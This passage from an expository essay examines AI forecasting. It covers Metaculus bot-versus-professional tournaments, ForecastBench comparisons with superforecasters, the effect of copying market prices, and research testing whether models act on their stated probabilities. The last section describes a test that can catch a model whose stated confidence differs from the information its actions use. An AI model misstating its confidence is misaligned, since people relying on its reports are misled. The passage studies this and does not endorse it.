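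The argument is convincing about what the tests reward, but it doesn't prove that they made any particular model overconfident, because developers train on many other signals too. It also explains only why models guess, which is different from misstating their confidence. A model could guess a birthday, add that it is 1% sure, and lose nothing on a test that checks only the date.

### Forecasting events that have not happened

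A model may have read the answers to exam questions during training. Some researchers test forecasting on past events, but information about the outcome can leak into the model's data or searches. For this reason, *AI forecasting in 2026* advises readers to distrust early claims that AI had beaten the best humans. Questions about the future avoid this problem.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has run tournaments that compare AI systems (bots) with a team of ten professional human forecasters. In the spring of 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The professionals answered 99 of these, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus then compared the professionals' combined forecasts with those of a team of ten leading bots. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the probability the bot team gave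 to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave to it, so a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Score of the bot team | Significant win for the humans? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
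| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

A score of −20 on such a question means that the humans gave the outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did. At −0.26 the difference is about 0.3%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap, so chance could easily explain it. The individual results still favour people a little, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the team of ten.

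In September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The cup rewarded forecasters for being close to the right answer and for getting there early. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard from two weeks before the end, when a bot was first with 661 points and a human was second with 621. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and with so many entrants, luck helps decide who wins.

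### What ForecastBench measures

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 its organizer, the Forecasting Research Institute, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A test of whether the leading system, from Cassi AI, was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

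These p-values mean that the data don't rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either. The humans and the machines have also never forecast the same questions. The superforecasters took part only once, in July 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute compares the two groups using a statistical adjustment that it admits grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams, and hardly updated their forecasts. The institute plans a new human round for autumn 2026.

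Half of the questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms. Forecasters see the current market price, which is a probability, so they can do well by copying it. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an earlier model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), calculates how much copying helps a forecaster on the index, which is based on the Brier score and is higher for better forecasts.

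| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
| The institute's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models did little better than a forecaster who always says 50% when they weren't given the market price, and they were less accurate than the price itself when they were. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for running so many tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters each beat the market when tested alone. Copying the market price is a reasonable way to make a decision, since market prices are good forecasts. But like the strategies that pass calibration tests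 without knowledge, it lets a forecaster score well without any information of its own about the event.

### What the scores leave open

A good score may also belong to a whole system rather than to one model. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final number, which may not be the credence of any of the models. Even a single model's forecast depends on its instructions. Metaculus tells the models it runs itself that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. If different instructions would have produced a different number, it is unclear which number was the model's credence before anyone asked.

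Most of the questions in these tests ask whether something will happen, but expected utility needs the probability of each outcome given each action. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts there think the systems have improved but still trail the best humans. Even a good conditional forecast may not show what an action causes. An economy may do badly after a party wins because it was already doing badly, which helped the party win. To separate causation from correlation, the institute is using a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

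The tournaments also cover only months. Nobody has had time to check how well AI systems forecast events that are years away, and both humans and machines have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself. Astral Codex Ten reports one suggestion that these errors are all the same error, because different AI abilities tend to advance together. If so, a long list of missed forecasts about AI would test the forecasters about as well as one missed forecast.

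### Acting on the stated probability

The robot in the first table states a probability of 0.05 but pays for inspections as if the probability were above 0.10. It may not be relying on its stated figure, or it may give failure more weight than the engineer intended. We can't tell which from its choices alone. In a related puzzle about advice, Neth points out that if we infer someone's credences by assuming that she maximizes expected utility, we can never find that she fails to. To find out whether a model acts on its credences, researchers need to measure them separately from its choices.

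Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, obtain the stated probability and the action separately, then check whether the action gives information about the truth beyond what the stated probability gives. Suppose the robot states 0.05 on each of 1,000 days and the joint would fail on 50 of them, so the stated probability is calibrated. Suppose also that the robot stops on 200 days, including 30 of those 50, and carries on for the other 800. The joint would fail on 15% of the days when the robot stops and only 2.5% of the rest. Whatever its utilities, a rational agent whose real credence was 0.05 every day could not choose its days so well, so the robot must be using information that its stated probability leaves out.

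This test can catch a false report, but a robot can pass it without using its credence. If the robot stopped every day, we could learn nothing about the joint from its actions.

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes another approach, which checks whether a model's choices change at the probability threshold where they should. The researchers ask the model for the probability five times, without mentioning any decision, and average the answers. They then present choices with the same threshold in different settings. For a threshold of 0.1, the model might be asked whether to pay 100 to avert a loss of 1,000, buy insurance for 100 that pays out 1,000, or stake 100 on a bet that wins 900. In each case, a model that maximizes expected money should pay if its probability is above 0.1 and refuse if it is below.

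*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses models' choices to infer the thresholds they actually follow. Capable models' stated probabilities were informative measures of belief. Less capable models often chose differently when the wording changed, although a degree of belief could still explain how their choices varied. Wording had little effect on the strongest models, which came much closer to applying the stated rule to the stated probability. A model that treats bets differently from insurance isn't necessarily irrational, since it may be risk-averse.

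This is the best evidence so far that a strong model's stated probability can serve as its credence, at least if a credence is whatever guides choice. Keeling and Street think researchers usually mean something more, an inner state that causes the choices. On either view, the stated probability can still be wrong. If the chance of a failure were 0.2, a robot that learned to act on its stated 0.05 would do worse than the present robot, which is inconsistent but stops for inspection.
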